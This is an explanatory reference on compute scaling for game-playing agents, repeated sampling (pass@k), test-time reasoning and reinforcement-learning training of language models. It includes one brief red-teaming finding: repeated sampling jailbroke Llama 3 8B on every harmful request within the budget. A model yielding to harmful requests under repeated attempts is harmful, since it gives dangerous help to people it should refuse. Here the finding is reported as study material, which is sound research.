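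Jones looked for sudden jumps in performance, which might have shown that an agent needed a key insight before it could improve, and found none. Doubling an agent's training gave it roughly a two-thirds chance of beating its earlier version (the formula gives 71%). Jones notes that a lottery would produce similar odds. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has computing power and the highest number wins, a player with twice as much wins two-thirds of the time. The lottery implies a gain of 400 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, but the figures for chess and Go are well below that.

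### Predicting a larger board

Suppose a researcher has trained agents only on small boards and found that perfect play takes 4.9 × 10¹³ operations on a 6×6 board and 3.4 × 10¹⁴ on a 7×7 board, about seven times as many. If that ratio holds for each step up in board size, a 9×9 board will take 7 × 7 = 49 times as many operations as the 7×7 board, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁶.

The formula gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶, but this agreement proves little, because the two starting figures come from the same formula and Jones fitted it to all the boards at once. For a proper test, Jones also fitted the formula to small boards alone and compared its predictions with the results on larger ones. The error was small and shrank exponentially as Jones added more small boards to the fit.

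The next table extends the formula to boards that Jones did not train on. The last column shows how an agent would do against a perfect opponent on each board if it had only as much training as perfect play on 9×9 requires.

| Board | Operations for perfect play | Score with the 9×9 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 50% |
| 8×8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 50% |
| 9×9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 50% |
| 10×10 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 8% |
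| 11×11 | 8.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7% |
| 19×19 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | practically 0% |

Each added row multiplies the compute required by the same amount, even though an agent on a fixed budget goes from perfect to almost hopeless within two rows. An 11×11 board would take the same graphics card about six days, and a 19×19 board would take it roughly 90,000 years. The 19×19 estimate is much less certain, because an error in the multiple compounds over ten rows. If each row multiplied the compute by 6 or by 8, the estimate would change by a factor of four or five.

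In the minimal model from the start of this reference, f is 7 for board games, so a developer whose effective compute grew fiftyfold a year would master two more rows every year.

### Training against thinking time

A developer can also strengthen a player by letting it search longer before each move. Jones found that on the 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to the point where it barely searched. The better choice depends on how much the agent will play. The extra training takes nine times the original training compute and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the search compute. It reduces total compute if the agent's search would otherwise use more than about ten times the original training compute.

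Extra search also has a limit. In Jones's data, the strength of any one network followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, with gains eventually slowing. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, found the same slowdown in a chess network trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The network had a rating of 1,658 without search.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
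|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Some of this decline may be due to draws, which made up more than half the games at the deepest setting. Later sections cover the same trade-off for language models.

### Games that scale less smoothly

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found similar laws in Connect Four and Pentago. To check that the pattern did not come from AlphaZero agents playing one another, they recalculated the ratings without those games, and the slope hardly changed.

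In the children's game Chomp, players take turns biting a rectangle out of a chocolate bar, and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero agents on several boards and checked their moves against an exact solution. In sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the agents found a winning move on every turn where one existed. They did so 61% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47% on a 10×11 board.

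On square boards, the first player can win by taking the piece diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirroring the opponent's moves. Nobody knows a comparable rule for rectangular boards in general. The 9×10 board is smaller than the 10×10 board but much harder, so board size is a poor measure of difficulty in Chomp. Kong and colleagues did not vary the amount of computing as Jones did, so more training might have helped. But when they added hints from the exact solution during training, the agents played all 60 test games on the 10×11 board without a mistake. This suggests that the networks could represent good play, but self-play had given them too little information to find it.

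### How far people and engines fall short

If both sides play perfectly, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw. Nobody has proved which it is for the starting position. For positions with up to seven pieces, computers have worked backwards from all the checkmates to build tablebases, which list the result of every position.

Anderson and colleagues used a six-piece chess tablebase to find errors in 880,000 positions from tournament games between top players and 24.6 million from three-minute online games between amateurs. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. The position affected the blunder rate more than the player's rating did. Players rated around 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the legal moves were blunders than 1200-rated players did when 30% were. A formula they fitted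 to the data implies that in the 90% positions, the tournament players blundered about 8% of the time and the amateurs about 38%.

An engine that gains many points from access to a tablebase must have been losing points in the endgame without it. Six-piece tablebases added about 16 points to Stockfish versions 7 to 11, but only 2.7 to version 15, so Stockfish has little left to gain in these endings. In positions with too many pieces for a tablebase, engines could still be making many mistakes that nobody can detect.

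### When draws hide progress

Top chess engines of similar strength now draw almost every game from balanced openings. Draws pull both scores towards 50%, so even a clear difference in strength produces a small rating gap. In an example from the Stockfish FAQ, an engine with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws scores 58.5%, a lead of 60 Elo points. If only the wins and losses counted, its lead would be about 390 points.

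Engine developers work around this by starting games from positions where one side has a clear advantage. They play each position twice, with the engines swapping sides, so neither engine benefits overall. They can also ignore tied pairs and compare only how many pairs each engine won. The table shows all these measures for Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14. Pair-based scores have their own unit, so they can be compared with each other but not with Elo points.

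| Lead of Stockfish 17 over Stockfish 14 | Ten seconds a game | One minute a game |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Elo, unbalanced openings | 165 | 164 |
| Pair score, balanced openings | 155 | 205 |
| Pair score, unbalanced openings | 185 | 221 |
| Extra time Stockfish 14 needs to draw level | about 6 times | about 16 times |

The engines appear to converge as they think longer only in the first row, which on its own could be read as a sign that both are approaching perfect play. The same problem explains the low figure for Stockfish 14 in the earlier table. Doubling its time from four minutes to eight added 12 Elo points with balanced openings and 42 with unbalanced ones, but about 50 on the pair score with either set. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, the engine tester Adam Hair reported a similar result for a different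 engine. Most of the apparent fall in returns at high levels disappeared when draws were left out.

The paired games also test whether an engine has reached the ceiling of perfect play. Two perfect players would tie every pair, because each would get the same result from the same side of a position. Stockfish 17 won 38% of the one-minute pairs from balanced openings and 85% from unbalanced ones, so Stockfish 14 was not at the ceiling. Tied pairs would not prove perfection, however, since two engines may make the same mistakes. Jones could be more confident about Hex because the agents matched an opponent known to be perfect.

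When scores level off, a forecaster should change the test before concluding that progress has stopped. If scores differ again on harder or less balanced positions, the old test caused the plateau. If extra computing makes no difference on any test, and the player also matches a known perfect solution, the limit is real. The best chess engines have kept improving. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cited their steady improvement as a reason to doubt that they were near optimal play, and Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, 29 points above its predecessor in short games and 19 points above it in very long ones.

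### What carries over to open-ended fields

Chess engines passed the best humans and kept improving, even though every gain of 242 rating points took about ten times the computing power. Thompson and colleagues give Stockfish 13 a rating of 3547, which is 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, the highest any human has reached. At the historical rate, that lead corresponds to roughly 560 times the computing power, or about twenty years of growth at the 38% a year they measured. The lead is approximate, because engines and people now play in separate pools. But it is large enough to show that the growing need for computing power did not stop progress near the human level, and that the human level was far below the limit.

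Mathematics has no equivalent of perfect play. A theorem can be proved only once, and a 9×9 board mastered only once, but there is always a harder problem or a larger board. For forecasts about mathematics, the Hex experiment's finding that each added row takes seven times as much compute is therefore more useful than the limit on performance on each board.

The regularity of the Hex results is harder to rely on elsewhere. Hex boards of different sizes share the same rules, so Jones could use small experiments to measure how much compute each added row requires, then extrapolate. Mathematical problems don't come in such an orderly series, and one may have a short solution that makes it far easier than similar problems, as a square Chomp board does. Games also provide steady feedback, because a program that plays itself always has an equally strong opponent and learns from every win and loss.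 An AI working on an open conjecture may get no sign of success until it has a complete proof, unless someone breaks the problem into smaller steps that it can check.

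## What harder problems cost a model already trained

A trained Hex network plays better when it searches longer before each move. A trained language model can also solve harder problems when it uses more computation on each one. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or attempt the problem many times while a checker looks for a correct answer. A search program can also examine unfinished attempts and continue only the promising ones, or many copies of the model can work together.

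### The chance of success in k attempts

Repeated attempts are the simplest method to analyse. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt at a problem has a probability p of 1/1,000 of succeeding, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The average is one success per thousand attempts, but some batches contain two or three and others none. A 50% chance of at least one success takes about 690 attempts, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. If p is ten times smaller, both chances take about ten times as many attempts, so the number of attempts needed to solve a problem is roughly proportional to 1/p. A model's pass@k on a whole test is the average of its pass@k on the individual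 problems.

*DecompRL* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty as −log p, where p is the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. Each further unit of difficulty therefore multiplies the expected number of attempts by the same factor. Because this exponential rise follows from the definition, it is not evidence of diminishing returns.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how many more problems models solve when given repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from solving 0.02% of competitive programming problems to 7.1% with 10,000 attempts at each. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per fault from the cheap DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for a total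 of $10.80, while one attempt per fault from GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

### Why a whole test improves more slowly than each problem

According to the formula, the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues found that average results across a whole test usually improved much more slowly, roughly as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues traced the difference to the mix of problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025).

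Suppose half of a test's problems have a success probability of 1/10 per attempt, a quarter have 1/100, an eighth have 1/1,000, and so on. The table gives the share of problems left unsolved.

| Attempts | p = 1/10 | p = 1/100 | p = 1/1,000 | p = 1/10,000 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 90% | 16% |
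| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 37% | 8% |

At each level of difficulty, a model often fails to solve a problem until the number of attempts approaches 1/p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Beyond that point, it rarely fails. Across the whole test, making ten times as many attempts only halves the share of unsolved problems, because the extra attempts solve most of the problems at one more level of difficulty but few at the harder levels.

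The same argument works when difficulty varies continuously. Suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is C p^(b−1), where a smaller b means a larger proportion of very hard problems. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it. The share of problems with p below 1/k is the integral of the density from 0 to 1/k, which is (C/b) k^(−b), so the unsolved share falls as k^(−b). An exact calculation, which weights each problem by its chance of remaining unsolved after k attempts, changes the constant but not the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the density near zero must have this form if the average follows a power law with exponent b.

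Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if b is 1, four times as many if b is 0.5, and about a thousand times as many if b is 0.1. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct left 17.1% of a set of competition mathematics problems unsolved after 100 attempts and 1.6% after 10,000. This corresponds to an average b of about 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on 128 of these mathematics problems with the Pythia family of models. Failure fell exponentially on each problem and as a power law on average. They also explained an exception in jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. Llama 3 8B's rate of resisting these requests fell faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the sampling budget, which left no tail of very hard cases.

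The exponent b depends on both the model and the test. Adding a few dozen nearly impossible problems to the test lowers b without any change to the model. Training can raise b by thinning out the tail of hard problems, though in the simplified model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), the task limits how far this can go.

### Forecasting the curve for a new model

Suppose a forecaster runs 100 attempts on each of 200 problems, and the model never solves 44 of them, or 22%. The forecaster can use the same data to calculate the unsolved share after 10 attempts, averaging over every possible set of 10 from the 100. If that share is 44%, then a tenfold increase in attempts halved it, so b is about 0.3. The forecaster would then predict that 11% remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts and 5.5% after 10,000. To test the first prediction, the forecaster can run 900 more attempts on each of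 the 44 unsolved problems. The model should solve about half of them.

Estimating the exponent from two points is crude, and fitting a straight line to many points on a logarithmic chart is not much better. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that all the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent. The early part of the curve may also reflect moderately hard problems, while the later part depends on the hardest ones. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each problem, and they direct most of the attempts to the problems with the fewest successes. Their forecasts came closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 actual attempts per problem.

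Even when a curve fits well, its forecast depends on what the forecaster assumes about problems too hard to show up in the sample. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) used records published by Brown and colleagues to calculate every forecast compatible with a given number of attempts per problem, without assuming a shape for the tail. The table shows the resulting ranges for the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

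| Test and model | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts | Estimate from 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 0.09–17% | 6.6–6.8% | 6.7% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% | 3.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama 3 70B | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests (programming), Llama 3 70B | 50–78% | 71% | 71% |

These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so they would be wider for a real test with 100 or 200 problems. Adding problems can narrow the forecast only to the range shown, and narrowing it further takes more attempts at each problem. In these cases 64 attempts per problem were enough, but they won't be for every test.

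The school mathematics problems also show how a smooth curve can fail. The model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time. A beta distribution cannot account for such an outlier, and it predicted that about 0.001% of the problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which was about 200 times too low. Singh and Singh recommend reporting the full range next to any forecast from a fitted curve.

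*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) estimates when extra compute stops helping by comparing success at successive budgets. It places the plateau just after the last increase that brought a statistically clear gain. On a small test, this method will place the plateau too early, because the margin of error hides real but modest gains.

### When extra attempts are wasted

A checker that is good enough for easy problems may be useless for hard ones. Suppose a checker accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers. If the model is right once in ten attempts, about 99% of the answers that pass are correct. That share falls to half if the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and to 1% if it is right once in 100,000. The share is about p / (p + e), where p is the model's success rate per attempt and e is the checker's rate of false acceptance, so e must fall as fast as p to keep the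 share constant. Lean's strict checking of proofs is therefore most valuable on the hardest problems.

Checkers also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 programming problems had reference solutions that failed the problem's own tests. On the school mathematics test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on only one problem, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

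Without any checker, the user has to choose among the answers, usually by taking the most common one. On competition mathematics, the 8B model's vote was right 40.5% of the time with 100 attempts and at best 41.4% with 10,000, although the model had by then produced a correct answer to 98.4% of the problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that a vote converges on the model's most likely answer, so if that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose it. The vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts.

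A model's attempts at a problem can also fail for the same reason, such as a misreading that it repeats almost every time. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at half the problems and on none at the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, and from that rate the formula predicts that 50 attempts at each problem will solve 99.5% of the problems, when the true figure is 50%. Bay and Yearick prove that using the average success rate this way always gives an overestimate if difficulty varies. Applying the formula to each problem before averaging avoids this error.

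When a model never solves a problem, its chance of success per attempt, p, may be zero or just very small. If p were 3 in 10,000, there would be only a 5% chance of 10,000 straight failures, so that many failures make a higher p unlikely. But p could still be one in a million, which a hundredfold larger budget could reach, or one in 10³⁰. Llama 3 70B failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 programming problems. In such cases, better training, a hint or a different method is more likely to help than more attempts of the same kind.

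### Thinking longer or starting again

The probability p depends on how long each attempt is allowed to run. A short attempt may find the right idea but reach its length limit before finishing the proof. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) therefore separates finding a strategy from carrying it out.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding the right idea in each block of reasoning. Once it has the idea, it finishes the proof in the same block 20% of the time and in the next block otherwise. A user can divide eight blocks as follows.

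| Use of eight blocks | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|
| Eight attempts of one block | 15% |
| Four attempts of two blocks | 39% |
| One attempt of eight blocks | 53% |

A short attempt has to find the idea and finish the proof in one block, which happens 2% of the time, so the chance that at least one of eight short attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%. The long attempt almost always succeeds if it finds the idea before the last block. If the model always finished in the block where it found the idea, all three ways of dividing the blocks would give 57%. In this example, one long attempt is 3.6 times as likely to succeed as eight short ones, and this ratio grows as good ideas become rarer, reaching about 4.5 for very hard problems.

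Hasan and colleagues measured both parts on 57 olympiad problems that require written proofs. A block was 200,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the longest attempts ran to 1.6 million tokens. Given a sketch of a valid strategy in at most 25 words, GPT-5.5 finished within one block in 162 of 171 attempts. Its main difficulty was finding the idea, so short attempts predicted the value of longer ones well. Claude Opus 4.8 more often needed extra blocks to finish. Accounting for this reduced the error in the predicted number of successes among its 171 long attempts from about seven to three.

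Longer reasoning does not help every model. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, scored lower on multiple-choice questions after repeatedly revising its own answers than after answering once. A user can run a few long and short attempts on similar problems before committing a large budget to either.

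### Guided search and teams

Search can take far fewer attempts than repetition if a checker can recognise partial progress. Suppose a proof needs two ideas, and the model finds each once in 1,000 attempts but both in the same attempt only once in a million. If a checker can confirm the first idea on its own, the model needs about 1,000 attempts for each idea, or 2,000 in total. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) reports that success on many scientific discovery tasks stayed near zero under brute-force sampling, and that dividing the work into steps can make success on a step much more likely.

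Without a checker for partial work, a search program has to rely on weaker signals, such as the model's own confidence. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs up to 32 solutions side by side, drops those in which the model is least sure of its next words, and copies the others. This raised the success rate of single answers on hard competition problems by 6.1 percentage points on average. However, a model can be confident and wrong, and the gain is small compared with what a reliable step-by-step checker can offer.

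Teams of agents mainly save time. Noam Brown, who works on them at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that a team uses compute less efficiently than one long run because no single agent has the whole context. But a single run can take too long to be useful. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with 10,000 agents that wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. One agent working at the same average speed would have needed about a century.

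### Which problems gain most

Under the pass@k formula, extra attempts help most on hard problems that the model sometimes solves. If a single attempt succeeds 17% of the time, 16 attempts raise the success rate to 95%, the largest possible gain in percentage points for that number of attempts. The gain is only 10 points if a single attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and about 1.5 points if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. The largest gain shifts to harder problems as the number of attempts grows, and with 1,000 attempts it occurs when a single attempt succeeds about 0.7% of the time.

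Wunderlich and colleagues measured how the gains varied with difficulty, without using a checker. They sorted 1,000 multiple-choice questions by how often Llama 3.1 70B answered them correctly in 20 ordinary attempts. They then averaged the results of several methods, including voting, self-revision, debates between copies of the model, and systems in which some copies merge the answers of others.

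| Difficulty | One ordinary attempt | 15–20 times the compute | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (over 75% correct) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Medium (25–75%) | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 | 18% |
| Hard (under 25%) | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 | 10% |

Accuracy on the hard questions doubled, and they gained the most percentage points, but the extra compute removed a much larger share of the errors on easy questions. The gain in points is more useful to someone who needs a few more hard answers, and the share of errors left is more useful to someone who needs reliability. Even with 15 to 20 times the compute, the model still missed more than four-fifths of the hard questions, so the gain there is modest. These figures come from an old model that had to choose its answer without a checker, so newer reasoning models may gain much more on proofs or programs.

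At the largest budgets, merging answers reached 71.4% on the whole set and voting reached 68.7%, compared with 64.3% for a single attempt. Voting levelled off after about ten answers, while merging was still improving at the largest budget.

### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of solving a given problem has been falling quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI estimates the price of a fixed level of intelligence drops fortyfold a year. OpenAI sells this product, and an average can hide large differences between tasks. Market prices for tokens have also fallen, with an index cited in ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* dropping from over $2 per million in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September. The index doesn't measure the price per task, since a model may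 write more tokens on a harder problem.

Bills have still risen. ITPro reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that requests to the company's large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per business user between April and November 2026, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. Businesses are using AI more and moving to more capable models.

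The cost of solving a given problem can fall while the cost of the hardest problem a user can afford stays the same or rises. If an attempt costs $1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, solving the problem costs $1,000 on average. When the price of an attempt falls fortyfold, the same problem costs $25. But a user who still has $1,000 can now afford 40,000 attempts, enough on average to solve a problem with about a 1 in 40,000 chance of success per attempt. The hardest problem within reach still costs $1,000, and it will cost more if the user's budget grows.

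METR (2026) measured what happens when agents keep spending on a problem near the limit of their ability. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people have already found most of the obvious improvements. METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 of human labour. It started six agent runs from a record set in March 2026 and looked for the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would have achieved as much for the same money.

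METR spent more than $10,000 in total and put this horizon at between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements and were cheaper than people at first, but their progress slowed sooner. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a less wasteful set-up would hardly change the horizon. These results are good evidence that returns can fall steeply within one problem, though they cover only one contest and agents working without human help. The newer models' longer horizons also suggest that, as models improve, agents can spend more before they become poor value.

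### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI has published some of the most recent figures on heavy use of agents. The table shows daily spending per researcher in 2026, at list prices for outside customers. The figures for February to June come from a chart that the programmer Simon Willison described. The August figure for the heaviest users is from Fortune (2026), and the September figures are from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

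| Month | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| February | near $0 | |
| April | about $50 | |
| June | about $150 | |
| August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for skilled labour, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of human work. The list price probably overstates what OpenAI pays to run the agents. The spending still suggests that researchers find the agents valuable, as do their survey answers. OpenAI reports that the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

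Much of the money paid for more agents working in parallel, so the figures do not show that each task has become more expensive. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents' daily working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks or tolerated more waste.

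Calculating the cost per solved task would require the number of tasks and the money spent on failures. If an attempt costs $100, each success costs $435 at the 23% success rate agents had in March on tasks of two to four hours, and $217 at October's 46%. The cost per success could have fallen while daily spending rose almost fiftyfold from April to October, but OpenAI has not released the data needed to check. TechRadar notes that the spending also doesn't establish that research is moving faster. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14, though models trained with the help of October's agents would not yet appear in the index.

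## What it costs to train a model for harder problems

Training can reduce the number of attempts that hard problems take. If it raises the model's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 per attempt to 1 in 10, similar problems will then take about ten attempts instead of a thousand. The standard training method for verifiable tasks is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to answers that an automatic checker accepted. Training starts from either a base model, which has learned only to predict text, or a model that has also been trained on worked examples. The cost of reaching harder problems depends largely on how often this starting model already solves them, because the model learns from its own successes.

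### One round of training

In a widely used version of the method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes a group of answers to one problem, often 16. A checker scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. The training program then compares every score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Finally, the program updates the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how much a single update can change the model.

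If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 answers fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A group of 16 answers is useful only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If p is the chance that one answer is right, the chance that the group contains both is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

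| Success rate per answer | Groups that teach something | Answers written per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 108 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 20 |
| 1 in 2 | almost 100% | 16 |
| 9 in 10 | 81% | 20 |
| 99 in 100 | 15% | 108 |

On hard problems, the compute needed to get a useful group rises roughly as 1/p, as does the compute needed to solve the problem by repeated attempts. Larger groups do not prevent this increase. When p is 1 in 1,000, a group of 1,000 answers will probably contain a success, but it takes about 63 times as much compute as a group of 16. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that varying the group size from 8 to 32 hardly changed the results when the total number of answers was fixed.

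Training therefore works best on problems near the limit of what the model can already do, and that limit rises as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues got better final results by dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. Hard problems need a stricter checker in training too, because training reinforces any wrong answers the checker accepts.

### How long an answer may run

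The success rate also depends on how many tokens the model may write before the program cuts it off. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, combine the limit and the difficulty of the problem in one number, the relative budget:

ξ = H / E[T],

where H is the token limit and E[T] is the average number of tokens that the starting model needs to reach a correct solution. The theory has three regimes. When ξ is far below 1, successes are so rare that the number of answers needed for learning explodes. When ξ is near 1, learning is most efficient. When ξ is much larger, learning remains stable, but each round adds less because the model already does well.

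In one mathematical model, a solution is a series of insights that arrive at random, at a steady average rate. For example, a problem might need ten insights and take 10,000 tokens on average.

| Token limit | Relative budget | Chance of success | Mixed groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 3% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 54% | almost 100% |
| 15,000 | 1.5 | 93% | 69% |
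| 20,000 | 2 | 99.5% | 8% |

Doubling the token limit from 2,500 to 5,000 makes success about a hundred times more likely, so a problem that seems hopeless in training may only need a higher limit.

In experiments on school and competition mathematics with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), Wachi and colleagues found almost no learning signal below a relative budget of about 0.8. The best results came at 1.5 to 2.0, which is higher than the table suggests. One reason is that the theory assumes a higher reward for earlier solutions, so a model can still learn from a group in which every answer is right. A single limit for a whole set of problems may also need to be higher to leave room for the harder ones. The theory covers only problems that the starting model can solve in a finite average time, so it does not address whether the model can learn to solve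 the rest through training.

### Fitting a curve to a training run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of graphics processor time to study how performance rises with training. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the success rate on problems that they had held out of training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the success rate the curve approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Late in a run, each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to the asymptote by about 2^B.

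In the largest test, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours. The curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. Three runs of the same recipe gave asymptotes within about two percentage points of one another. This lets a developer compare methods in short runs and pay for a long run of only the best one.

An early fit can still be badly wrong about the asymptote. The next table shows two runs that both start at 20%. One has an asymptote of 60%, a C_mid of 2,000 hours and a B of 1. The other has an asymptote of 100%, a C_mid of 8,000 hours and a B of about 0.8.

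| Processor-hours | Asymptote 60% | Asymptote 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 52% | 60% |
| 32,000 | 58% | 80% |

A forecaster who stopped at 2,000 hours could not tell the runs apart. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, declined to estimate asymptotes because most of their runs ended before the curve flattened. They instead fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

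Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted a straight line and a sigmoid to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and both fits were excellent. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. A good fit to past results is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling until the run has gone well past the point where the curve starts to level off.

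### Ceilings that move

Even a well-measured asymptote applies only to one model, one set of training problems and one recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised the asymptote from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the asymptote. Larger batches of problems had a similar effect, so in both cases the worse choice would have looked better in a short comparison. A much larger model also had a higher asymptote, and it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mainly changed how fast the model learned.

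Better pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, also makes reinforcement learning more productive. Shen and colleagues trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on puzzles. Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after it. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

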